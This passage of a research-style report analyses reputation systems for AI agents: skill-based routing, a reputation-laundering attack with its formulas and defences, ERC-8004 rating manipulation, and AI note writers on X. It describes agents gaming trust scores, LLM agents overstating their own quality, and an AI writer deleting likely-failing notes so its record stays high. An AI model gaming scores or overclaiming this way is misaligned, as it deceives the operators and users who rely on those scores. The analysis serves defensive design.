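The middle row is also an optimistic estimate of how a learned score would perform, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each skill using the same results they then scored. With 14 agents and an average of 24 tasks per skill, some of the winners were probably lucky. A deployed system would have to choose agents by their results on past tasks, and could lose part of the nine-task gain on new ones.

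Luck may also explain why the gain from choosing agents by skill varied across Xia and Wang's task sets. The gain in average score rose from 0.041 to between 0.059 and 0.089 when they split the tasks by difficulty, and fell to 0.010 on a harder set of 380 tasks. They attribute this to correlation, because the agents' results were less correlated across skills in the split groups and more correlated in the harder set. But the split groups had only 9 to 12 tasks per skill, while the harder set had about 48. With fewer tasks, lucky winners are more common and measured correlations tend to be weaker. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help separate the two explanations.

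The oracle also benefits from luck. If 14 identical agents each passed any task half the time, at random, an oracle that picked a successful agent afterwards would solve almost every task, but no score could predict which agent to pick. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, measured this kind of noise by having 14 current models answer 294 questions twice under identical settings. Between the two runs, 5.37% of the results changed.

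Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. By this count, the best single model got 245 questions right, choosing the best model for each of seven task types got 266, and the oracle got 274. Choosing by task type therefore gained 21 of the 29 questions that the oracle added to the best single model's total, or 72%, a far larger share than on AppWorld. The stricter counting probably explains part of the difference. The task types also varied much more, from mathematics to following instructions, whereas every AppWorld task involves writing code to operate apps. Lee too chose and scored the models on the same questions.

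In Lee's test, a fixed trust rule achieved most of the gain. Lee assigned a model to each combination of task type and language in a table that was never updated. Using this table, the system answered 262 questions for $3.33, compared with 245 questions for $7.69 using the best single model. More detailed learned profiles can also help. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated each model's abilities on many separate skills and used these estimates to choose a model for each question. This achieved 65.46% accuracy, compared with 61.57% for the strongest single model.

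Using a better agent can help more than choosing better among weak ones. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small recent models solved 78.0% and 81.5% of AppWorld's normal test set before any further learning. Each model alone did about as well as the oracle did with the 14 older agents.

### One easy task is enough

Suppose an attacker, X, joins the three agents in the earlier example. It has passed one note task and has never attempted a phone task. With *B* note tasks and an average result of *s*, its phone score is

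(β × *B* × *s*) / (β × *B*) = *s*

β and *B* cancel, so X's phone score equals its note score. That score is 1 after a single task, which is higher than B's 0.86. A smaller β doesn't help, because it shrinks the borrowed evidence equally in the top and bottom of the fraction, and X has no direct evidence to outweigh it.

Xia and Wang tested this attack on the AppWorld records with β at 0.1. The attacker had a perfect record on simple note-taking and no record on phone tasks, at which it was useless. The agents' results on the two skills correlated at 0.861, so borrowing between them seemed well justified. The system chose the attacker for phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. This figure must refer to phone tasks alone, because losing one skill in seven could raise the average regret by at most 1/7.

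Xia and Wang also report a minimum β of 0.05 for the attack, which seems to contradict the formula, because if β cancels, any positive value should be enough. 0.05 was probably the smallest positive value they tried, although they don't say so. Treating 0.04 as safe would be a mistake. At a β of 0, the attacker has no score and the attack fails.

For the same reason, their choice of 0.1 for β does not protect against this attacker. They chose a low value partly because an attacker's success in the simulation rose gradually with β, up to 0.34. Success can rise gradually only if some direct evidence stops β from cancelling.

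The attack can also mislead an operator who is deciding whether to use skill scores. Xia and Wang propose using existing records to measure how much the best agent for each skill gains over the best single agent. For the attacked pair of skills, the gain was 0.19 without the attacker's record. When they included that record, the gain became a loss of 0.06, because an agent with perfect results on notes and no other results has a perfect overall average. An operator who trusted this result would go back to one global score, and the attacker would rank first on it.

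The regret of 0.94 describes the system before it learns anything from the attack. The program checks every result, so once X fails a phone task, its phone score drops from 1 to 0.09. If the system updates scores after every task, X gets only one phone task, but it can then return under a new name, pass another note task and get another phone task. Xia and Wang found that an attacker could split 24 note tasks among as many as six identities and still succeed. By the formula, 24 identities with one note task each would work equally well.

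*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) uses "reputation laundering" in another sense, to mean passing trust through a respectable intermediary, as in the networks of ratings that EigenTrust uses. Xia and Wang's attacker needs no intermediary or false ratings.

### Which defences work

Several natural defences fail because they change numbers that cancel out. Limiting how many note tasks count towards a score doesn't help, because a single task is enough for the attack. Capping the amount of borrowed evidence fails too, because the attacker has no other evidence. Adaptive borrowing, which was safer with honest agents, also leaves the regret at 0.94. The skills are correlated among honest agents, so the system still borrows, with a weight of 0.086 instead of 0.1.

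Xia and Wang flagged agents that had perfect results on the easy skill and no record on the target skill. In their test, this rule caught every successful attacker without false alarms, but regret stayed the same because the system took no action on the flags. The rule is also easy to evade. An attacker that deliberately failed one of 24 note tasks would avoid the flag and still have a phone score of 0.96, which would probably be enough to win.

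The defence that worked was an evidence gate, which blocks borrowing reputation from other skills for any agent that has never attempted the target skill. It cut regret from 0.94 to 0 and kept the honest gain of 0.19. The learned score's safety from this attack therefore depends on a fixed trust rule, which a designer sets in advance and success at other skills cannot override.

The gate also shuts out honest newcomers. An honest agent with 24 perfect note tasks and no phone tasks has the same record as the attacker, so it gets no phone score. It can earn one only if the system sometimes gives phone tasks to agents without a phone score, as EigenTrust does with downloads. These trials may fail, so the system should use tasks where failure would do little harm.

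An attacker can pass the gate by attempting a phone task and failing it. It then has direct evidence, so the system borrows for it again, but the failure stays in its record. With *f* failures on phone tasks and *B* perfect note tasks, its phone score is

β*B* / (β*B* + *f*)

The number of note tasks the attacker needs now depends on β and *B*. After one failure, Xia and Wang's attacker needed 64 note tasks to win phone tasks again, for a score of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two or more failures, it did not succeed with up to 64 note tasks. The formula suggests that it would have needed about 128 after two failures. Halving β would also double the number of note tasks required.

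The attacker has to rebuild its score after every phone task it wins and then fails. If it fails one, its score drops to 0.76 and it needs about 64 more note tasks to win another. Requiring 64 note tasks is a large improvement on requiring one, but whether it is enough depends on what a note task costs the attacker, which may be a few cents if the attacker is a program.

The figure of 64 applies only to an attacker that cannot pass a phone task. If it passes one easy phone task, its direct and borrowed scores are both 1, so its phone score is 1 after a single note task. The gate requires one attempt, which is very weak evidence about an agent that is competent but malicious. An operator could require ten attempts, but honest newcomers would then have to wait longer to benefit from borrowing, which is most useful when direct evidence is scarce.

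A gentler fix would be to start every agent with neutral evidence, as the beta reputation score does. Suppose the system adds one success and one failure to each phone record before computing the score. After one note task, X would score 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, compared with 0.83 for B. X would need 41 note tasks to overtake B, or 92 if β were 0.05. Limits on the number of note tasks would also start to work. Xia and Wang did not test this fix. It is another hand-set rule, but it doesn't exclude newcomers completely.

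The neutral evidence must not depend on the agent's own successes elsewhere. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) fills gaps in sparse records with an estimate based on the difficulty of the task group and the model's overall performance. This is sensible for honest models, and success on tasks that every model passes would add little to the estimate. But an agent that did better than the others at notes would still raise its estimated ability at phone tasks, which would again allow laundering.

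### Self-claimed quality and verified identity

A system with no record of the agents available can do worse by trusting their own claims about their quality than by choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. A system that always chose the highest claim sent every task to an agent that had exaggerated, and got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random.

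This result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations of the two, and choosing agents by their self-claims did worse than choosing at random in ten of them, mostly those with at least 30% dishonest agents and fairly large exaggerations. When few agents exaggerate, or the exaggerations are small, even unverified claims can work better than random choice.

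Prakash also tried three agents running on Claude models. The weakest, which was told to answer in one or two sentences, claimed to be the best. Choosing agents by their claims gave an average grade of 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random gave 9.30. The test had only ten tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Always choosing the strongest model also gave 9.30, so even a correct ranking did no better than random choice in this test.

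An agent can overstate its abilities without intending to deceive. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to attempt questions they can't solve, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at deciding when to pass a question on. But an owner whose agent is paid per task has little reason to train it to turn down work.

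Prakash proposes labelling each agent's quality score with its source: the agent itself, the system's own observations, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. A system could then ignore unsupported claims. In the simulation, choosing agents by "attested" quality gave an average of 0.95. However, that version used each agent's true quality as the attested score, so it did not test how accurate a real attestation service would be.

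Attestation does not stop laundering, because the launderer makes no false claim. A third party can truthfully confirm who X is and that it passed its note task. The system's mistake is to infer from this that X will do well on phone tasks. Prakash's scheme ties each quality score to a skill, which would block the attack if the system never used scores from one skill to judge another. But the system would then again choose C over B based on two phone tasks.

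Verified identity can still limit how often the attack works. If X cannot change its name, its first failed phone task stays on its record, and it has to outweigh that failure before it can win another phone task. Otherwise, it can take a new name and start again after one note task. Xia and Wang do not claim to prevent attacks with many identities, and Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent them. The gate and verified names work best together, because the gate requires each new identity to attempt a phone task before it can borrow reputation, and verified names limit how many identities one owner can use.

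## A public registry of agent ratings: ERC-8004

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations or small experiments, where researchers decided who could join. ERC-8004 is a public standard under which anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, for agents that deal with strangers from other organisations. The standard went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger shared by many computers. Programs called contracts run on it, each new record costs a fee, and nobody can erase a record afterwards.

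The standard describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings.
- The validation registry would store independent checks, in which a validator re-runs a job or verifies a proof and returns a result from 0 to 100. It is still a plan. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, a documentation page for one of the main networks, lists contracts only for identity and reputation.

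ERC-8004 records ratings of agents but doesn't define a formula for turning them into a reputation. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels called tags, and an optional link to a longer file. To get a summary, a program specifies the reviewers and the tag, and the contract returns the number of matching ratings and their plain average. Two programs that specify different reviewers can therefore get different scores for the same agent. CryptoSlate compares the registry to a shared record of events from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can compute their own scores.

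### One rating from payment to use

Suppose agent A needs a translation and finds agent B in the identity registry.

1. A asks B's server for the translation. The server replies with a price of $1, using x402, a payment protocol for software.
2. A signs an authorisation, and a third party moves $1 in USDC, a digital dollar, from A's account to B's. B delivers the translation.
3. A sends the reputation registry B's number, a value of 95 and the tag "quality". A can add a link to a file that identifies the payment, but doesn't have to. The contract checks that A is not B's registered owner or operator, then records the rating.
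4. Agent C later considers hiring B. It asks for the average of the "quality" ratings from a list of reviewers it trusts. A's 95 counts only if A is on that list.

C could also rely on a website's score. QuickNode (2026) describes one such website, an explorer that counts a rating only if the reviewer has not withdrawn it, its value is between 0 and 100, and its tag is on an approved list. These are hand-set rules for reading other people's ratings, and another website may set different ones.

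The third step works even if the first two never happened. Agent 14645 received ratings of 80 and 84 on 30 January 2026. The comment with the 80, in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), is "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." It praises the standard but does not describe the agent. The file for the 84, also on QuickNode, is just as general, and neither file has a tag or proof of payment.

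Earlier drafts let A rate B only if B had authorised it when accepting the task, and a later draft on Ethereum's standards site limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The live version dropped both restrictions. Prior authorisation would have kept strangers from slandering B, but it would have offered little protection against false praise because B could still have authorised its own fake customers.

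### Many registrations, few working services

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registry's records up to 13 May 2026 from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings, but no validation registry in use.

Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. Many others were near copies. Almost all of the 49,187 agents that shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" were on BNB. Bulk registration does not prove fraud, because a platform may register agents for its customers. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

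The registry has grown since then. At the start of December 2026, Aspern, a commercial data site that covers more blockchains, counted 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings. But a declared service may not work. When Aspern contacted 2,088 of the agents' servers on 30 November, only 279 answered properly. About one agent in ten had been rated, and 92% of those had exactly one rater.

Few of the raters seem to be agents. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied only Ethereum, up to 9 June, and found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents had no rater. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, and agents seldom rated one another. An agent that rates from an unregistered account looks the same as a person, so agents' true share of ratings could be higher. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many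 registrations and little activity.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be reliable, and found that the registry meets none of them.

An average is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 recorded an agent's revenue. An agent with three quality ratings of 95 and one revenue record of 1,600 would have an average of 471. Filtering by a single tag helps only partly, because reviewers use the same tag in different ways. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently giving stars out of five and others points out of 100. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the developer of the CardZero payment wallet suggests attaching to each rating a digital fingerprint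 of the published scoring rules behind it, so that readers could average only ratings made under the same rules.

A few false ratings must not be able to move the average far. The contract accepts any value up to 10^38, positive or negative, so one rating is enough. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target τ, an attacker submits

value = (*n* + 1) τ − *n m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

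Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, since one zero would lower the average only to 99.8. But the attacker could still bring it below 90 with 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents at Base's median fee. If the registry used the median rating instead of the average, the attacker would need about as many false ratings as there were real ones, at a cost of about $4. The attacker could send them all from one account, as the registry allows repeat ratings and one reviewer on Base gave the same agent 1,181 of them.

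Each rating must also come from a real interaction. Among ratings with a readable file, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BNB and 98.7% on Base listed neither a payment nor a task. Honest reviewers might have left these details out, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone in the way that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others made no x402 payment with the accounts they used for reviewing, but they may still have had a real interaction by using a free service, paying in some other way or paying from a second account.

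Finally, manipulating ratings must cost more than the attacker can gain. A reviewer pays only the blockchain's fee, which has a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needed one false rating to cross a score of 90, which Xiong and colleagues treat as the threshold for trust. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and $0.70 is little incentive to cheat. The more serious problem is that the fee would be the same for an agent that handled payments of $10,000.

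### How many reviewers were Sybils

Xiong and colleagues then looked for Sybils, the multiple identities that one party creates to gain influence. The table gives their counts.

| | Ethereum | BNB | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
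| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Another table in the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row. These differences hardly change the conclusion, but the two tables also disagree about agents on Base that kept some ratings. The flagged ratings had lowered these agents' scores by a median of 9.0 points in one table and 0.2 in the other.

On Ethereum, flagged reviewers favoured agents that looked useful. They had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service. Removing the flagged ratings lowered these agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points where other ratings remained. On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost everything, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file. Those agents had no address through which anyone could hire them, so the ratings were probably not meant to win customers.

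Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing where their money came from. A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it. They found the first account to send money to each reviewer and traced the funds back to their source. They then grouped reviewers with a common source, even across blockchains, and flagged everyone in the group.

They state no minimum group size, so two reviewers with the same funder would apparently count as a group. They also don't mention excluding cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange often pays withdrawals to many customers from a single account, which would make strangers look like a group. A company that paid its users' first fees would have the same effect. They don't estimate how often the method is wrong.

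The method can also miss Sybils, because it ignores money that arrives through a contract. Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewers on Base that one operator had funded in this way. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the reviewers never did anything again.

The payment records suggest that false positives could be common in at least one group, the ratings on Base that came with a payment proof. The method flagged 713 of these 770 ratings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs mean little, because nobody verifies them. But they also traced 668 of the proofs to real payments into one marketplace's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the job is done. Only 57 ratings with proofs were not flagged, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings cited a real payment. Some reviewers may have staged the purchases or copied somebody else's payment number, but others may have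 been real customers whose accounts the marketplace had funded.

False positives would affect some findings much more than others. The method flagged 45 reviewers on BNB. Twenty of them shared a funder and wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74% of BNB's total, and nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. Even if the other 25 reviewers were all honest, most of BNB's ratings would still have come from one group. But those twenty rated only 312 agents, while the paper counts 3,356 BNB agents as having no valid rating, so that count depends mainly on whether the method was right about the other 25.

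The groups that Xiong and colleagues describe in detail wrote only 90 ratings on Ethereum and 800 on Base, so the evidence there is harder to judge. Wrongly flagging a reviewer can also remove the whole record of any agent that only that reviewer has rated.

Even if the method scored low, though, the ratings would still be unreliable. The other failures don't depend on who the reviewers are, and in Aspern's count, which uses no funding data, ten addresses wrote 34% of all ratings.

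### The designers' warning and the proposed changes

The designers had warned in the draft on Ethereum's site that Sybils can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and that a summary covering all reviewers is open to this attack. They expect other people to build services that rate the reviewers. According to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual for a software library, a program using the live version has to name at least one reviewer to get a summary. This is a weak safeguard, because the registry also lists everyone who has rated an agent, and a careless program can request a summary using that whole list.

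Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving feedback, which they do not report. The published warning is a fair answer to the criticism that the plain average is unreliable, since the designers never recommended relying on it. It is less convincing as a plan, because Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Meanwhile, HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, part of another agent standard, already collects and stores each agent's average rating and number of ratings.

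Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard itself set a unit and range for each tag, combine ratings with a median or trimmed average, and cap the influence of each reviewer and of each group with a common funder. They also want every rating to cite a payment or task that the registry can verify. Influence should cost more as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false. They would let reputations move between blockchains only after these changes, because false ratings from the weakest network would otherwise spread to the rest.

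### Chosen reviewers, payments and independent checks

Letting readers choose their reviewers is the only one of these defences that already works. A Sybil that is not on a reader's list has no influence, however many copies it makes. The list is a fixed trust rule, like the pre-trusted peers in EigenTrust, but the agents' scores are still learned from the chosen reviewers' ratings. Because 92% of rated agents have a single rater, any short list will leave most agents without a score. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests that catalogues of agents should reuse one another's ratings, which would give more agents a score but also spread any mistakes.

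Requiring raters to pay the agent they rate would make false criticism expensive. If a rival charges $1, an attacker would have to pay it $1 for each rating, so the 171 zeros in the earlier example would cost $171 instead of 46 cents. False praise would remain cheap, because an owner who hires their own agent gets the money back. Giving larger payments more weight would not change this, since the owner would get those back too. A marketplace fee would make false praise more expensive because the owner cannot recover it. With a 10% fee, a hundred false ratings on $1 jobs would cost $10.

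Matching ratings to payments is also hard in practice. Several agents may share an account, so a payment into it doesn't show which one did the work. In the marketplace that Xiong and colleagues traced, the payment carries no job number, and the escrow account pays agents at addresses that differ from their registered ones. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread notes that when a company holds an agent's money, the payment carries the company's signature and not the agent's. Assay, a project its developer describes in the same thread, avoids the matching problem because its escrow contract writes the rating itself after each successful settlement.

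A payment shows that a sale took place, but not that the work was good. The validation registry would come closer to checking the work itself. A project called AgentChain, also described in the discussion thread, has built a version on a test network. The agent doing the work puts down a deposit and submits its result, which anyone has at least 24 hours to dispute. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until they reach a single step of the computation. This takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. The contract checks that step, the loser forfeits its deposit, and the registry records 100 or 0.

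This works only for computations that someone else can repeat exactly. Validators could instead use a cryptographic proof or sealed hardware to confirm that a particular program ran. But a program can run correctly and still produce bad output, so a poor translation could pass either check.

AgentBond, another project in the *ERC-8004* thread, uses deposits and a jury of three reviewers for work that only a reader can assess. If two of the three side with the client, the client receives the agent's deposit. An early proposal in the same thread would also require a deposit from anyone who reports an agent for misconduct. Both make dishonesty more expensive, but the outcome still depends on how the reviewers vote, and the agent could try to bribe or impersonate them.

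## AI note writers on X and the raters who score them

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, also relies on reviewers whom nobody checks, but it looks for agreement between reviewers who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Notes with good enough ratings get "helpful" status, and X displays them under the posts. A few notes get "not helpful" status, and most stay at "needs more ratings". Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but people still do the rating.

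X keeps a record of each AI writer, which sets how much it may write, and a record of each rater, which affects how much that person's ratings count.

### How an AI writer earns its quota

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, set out the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. An AI writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. It then writes test notes, and software checks the latest 50:

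- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- ClaimOpinion, a model trained on past ratings, predicts how raters would receive each note. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

The last check is lenient because, by definition, 80% of past helpful notes would pass the first threshold. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, five failed the ClaimOpinion check and 32 submitted notes for rating. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source.

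After admission, a writer's quota depends on its hit rate, which is its number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes. The system uses the higher of two hit rates, one for the last 14 days and one for the last 100 notes. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
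| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises linearly between these points, so a writer with a hit rate of 12% (15 helpful and 3 unhelpful notes out of 100) may write 110 notes a day. No writer may exceed five times its recent daily average. A writer with fewer than 20 notes gets 10 a day. A writer's quota falls to 5 if raters reject three of its last five decided notes, and to 2 if they reject eight of the last ten.

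Which posts a writer can see also depends on its record. Every writer gets a feed of about 430 posts a day on which several users have requested a note. The largest feed has about 24,400 posts a day, including many on which no user has formally requested a note. To get it, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, a rejection rate of at most 10%, and at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the last 90 days.

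X set all these thresholds by hand. The hit rate is learned, but fixed rules decide what it earns.

Raters judge each note separately, so a writer's good record doesn't help any particular note. This leaves little room for a build-up attack. A trusted writer that turned malicious could waste raters' time with up to 500 bad notes a day, but it would still have to persuade raters before X displayed any of them.

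However, a writer can protect its record by deleting a note before raters reject it. The note still counts in the total but not as unhelpful. If the writer in the example had deleted its three bad notes early, its hit rate would have been 15% and its quota 200 instead of 110. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses a model that deletes notes likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, which is the purpose Miller and colleagues give, but it also protects the writer's record.

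### How X scores a note

The main scoring model assumes that each rating is roughly

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The system estimates all these values, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone by finding the values that fit them best. The resulting viewpoint scale runs roughly from the political left to the right.

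When a rater and a note have similar viewpoints, the last term is positive and accounts for part of a good rating, so the model attributes less of the rating to the note's helpfulness. Under this model, a note reaches helpful status only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and every rater has a leniency of 0 and a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5. Notes P and Q each have eight helpful ratings and two unhelpful ones. All of P's helpful ratings come from one side and both unhelpful ones from the other. Q gets four helpful ratings and one unhelpful rating from each side.

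P's ratings fit the formula exactly if

1 = 0.2 + i_n + 0.5 f_n

0 = 0.2 + i_n − 0.5 f_n

This gives P a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 1. Raters on each side give Q an average rating of 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The system also pulls each value towards zero so that a few ratings can't produce an extreme score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the pull on a note's helpfulness is like adding about nine ratings that show no helpfulness. The pull on a note's viewpoint is a fifth as strong. The table shows the effect on the two notes if later ratings arrive in the same proportions.

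| Helpfulness | P (liked by one side) | Q (liked by both) |
|---|---|---|
| No pull towards zero | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| With the pull, 10 ratings | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| With the pull, 30 ratings | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Q crosses the threshold at 18 ratings. P never does, although the same share of its raters liked it.

Because of this pull, even a mildly supportive rating can push a note that has just passed the threshold back below it. In the example, a "somewhat helpful" rating is 0.3 above the general level, which is less than the threshold of 0.40.

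### How raters' records affect their weight

The model estimates each rater's leniency and viewpoint from their past ratings and adjusts for both. A helpful rating from someone with a leniency of 0.3 is 0.5 above what the model expects for an average note, compared with 0.8 for someone with a leniency of zero.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that drops a person's ratings unless at least two thirds of them match the notes' outcomes. Like other methods that estimate reliability from agreement, the filter can penalise people who are right when the consensus is wrong.

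Raters who pass the filter have equal influence on a note's estimated helpfulness after the model adjusts for leniency and viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) instead proposes a learned weight for each rater, which gives more influence to people whose ratings, after the same adjustments, track the helpfulness estimated from everyone's ratings. On popular notes, the proposed model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated coordinated attacks changed its scores much less. The researchers had no true labels for real notes, so accuracy here means consistency with other ratings.

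Goyal and colleagues also point out a weakness in how the standard model treats newcomers. It places a newcomer's viewpoint near zero until it has enough ratings to estimate it, so a new account looks neutral. EigenTrust, by contrast, gives a newcomer's ratings no weight.

### How well AI writers have done

Miller and colleagues report that the number of AI and human notes reaching helpful status each day grew by 86.0% in total between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. AI writers may not have caused all of this growth. In November 2025, X also added a second scoring model, the Gaussian scorer, which allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

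AI notes may also have replaced some human ones. In June 2026, the Community Writer alone produced 52% of helpful notes. If that share still held in September, other writers produced 48% of a total that had grown from 100 to 186, or about 89, so their helpful notes would have fallen by about 11%. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as additional to human writing, partly because 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human note. But some people may not have written one because an AI note was already there.

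Studies differ on whether AI or human notes succeed more often. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that 18.0% of their notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their writer did worse than the humans overall (first row of the table).

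| Notes compared | AI notes reaching helpful status (%) | Human notes reaching helpful status (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.07 | 18.02 |
| With at least 30 ratings | 27.94 | 27.04 |
| On the same post, written within an hour of each other | 21.58 | 22.79 |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the conflict. People can write about any post, including ones that few users care about, while AI writers get posts that users have already questioned. Human notes succeeded twice as often on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose as they did across the platform. The R Street comparison therefore probably makes AI writers look better than they are relative to people.

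Li and Bakker attribute their own AI writer's deficit to timing. The writer could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI notes. Later notes get less exposure, and the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with an underlying helpfulness of 0.5 would score 0.36 after 22 ratings and fail, but 0.43 after 51 ratings and pass.

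The other two rows of the table support this explanation, since the gap almost disappears when notes have enough ratings or similar starting times. The last row covers only 405 notes, so it can't rule out a modest difference either way. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 for helpfulness compared with 0.18.

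The delay matters less for writers with access to the largest feed, where posts now appear much sooner. In June 2026, the Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts that both it and another writer had annotated.

### What dishonest raters could do

X's data cannot show how often manipulation succeeds, because nobody knows each note's true helpfulness or each rater's motives. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and 10,750 raters, generated about 1.84 million ratings, and ran X's published code on them. They tested two tactics:

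- Some raters marked down any note good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters always did this, the algorithm published no truly helpful notes, and everything it did publish was unhelpful.
- Some raters marked down only good notes with a particular viewpoint. When about 20% of raters did this, they blocked all the good notes they targeted and left other notes unaffected.

The second tactic needed fewer people when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst case, 5% of raters could block 90% of the good notes they targeted.

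The attacks worked because the filter scores raters against outcomes that the raters produce. When there are only a few bad raters, they disagree with the outcomes and lose their influence. Once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings match the outcomes and the filter stops removing them.

This mechanism is more convincing than the exact percentages, which depend on how Truong and colleagues modelled the raters' behaviour. They matched the mix of ratings and the number of ratings per note to X's data, but had to invent the raters' motives. The bad raters also recognised every note that was truly helpful enough to publish, which real attackers could not do as reliably. Honest raters' behaviour matters too, because even with no bad raters or polarisation, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes.

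The percentages are also hard to convert into the number of accounts a real attack would need. X had about 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, so 12% would be about 138,000 accounts. But an attacker interested in one topic would need only enough accounts to influence the notes on that topic.

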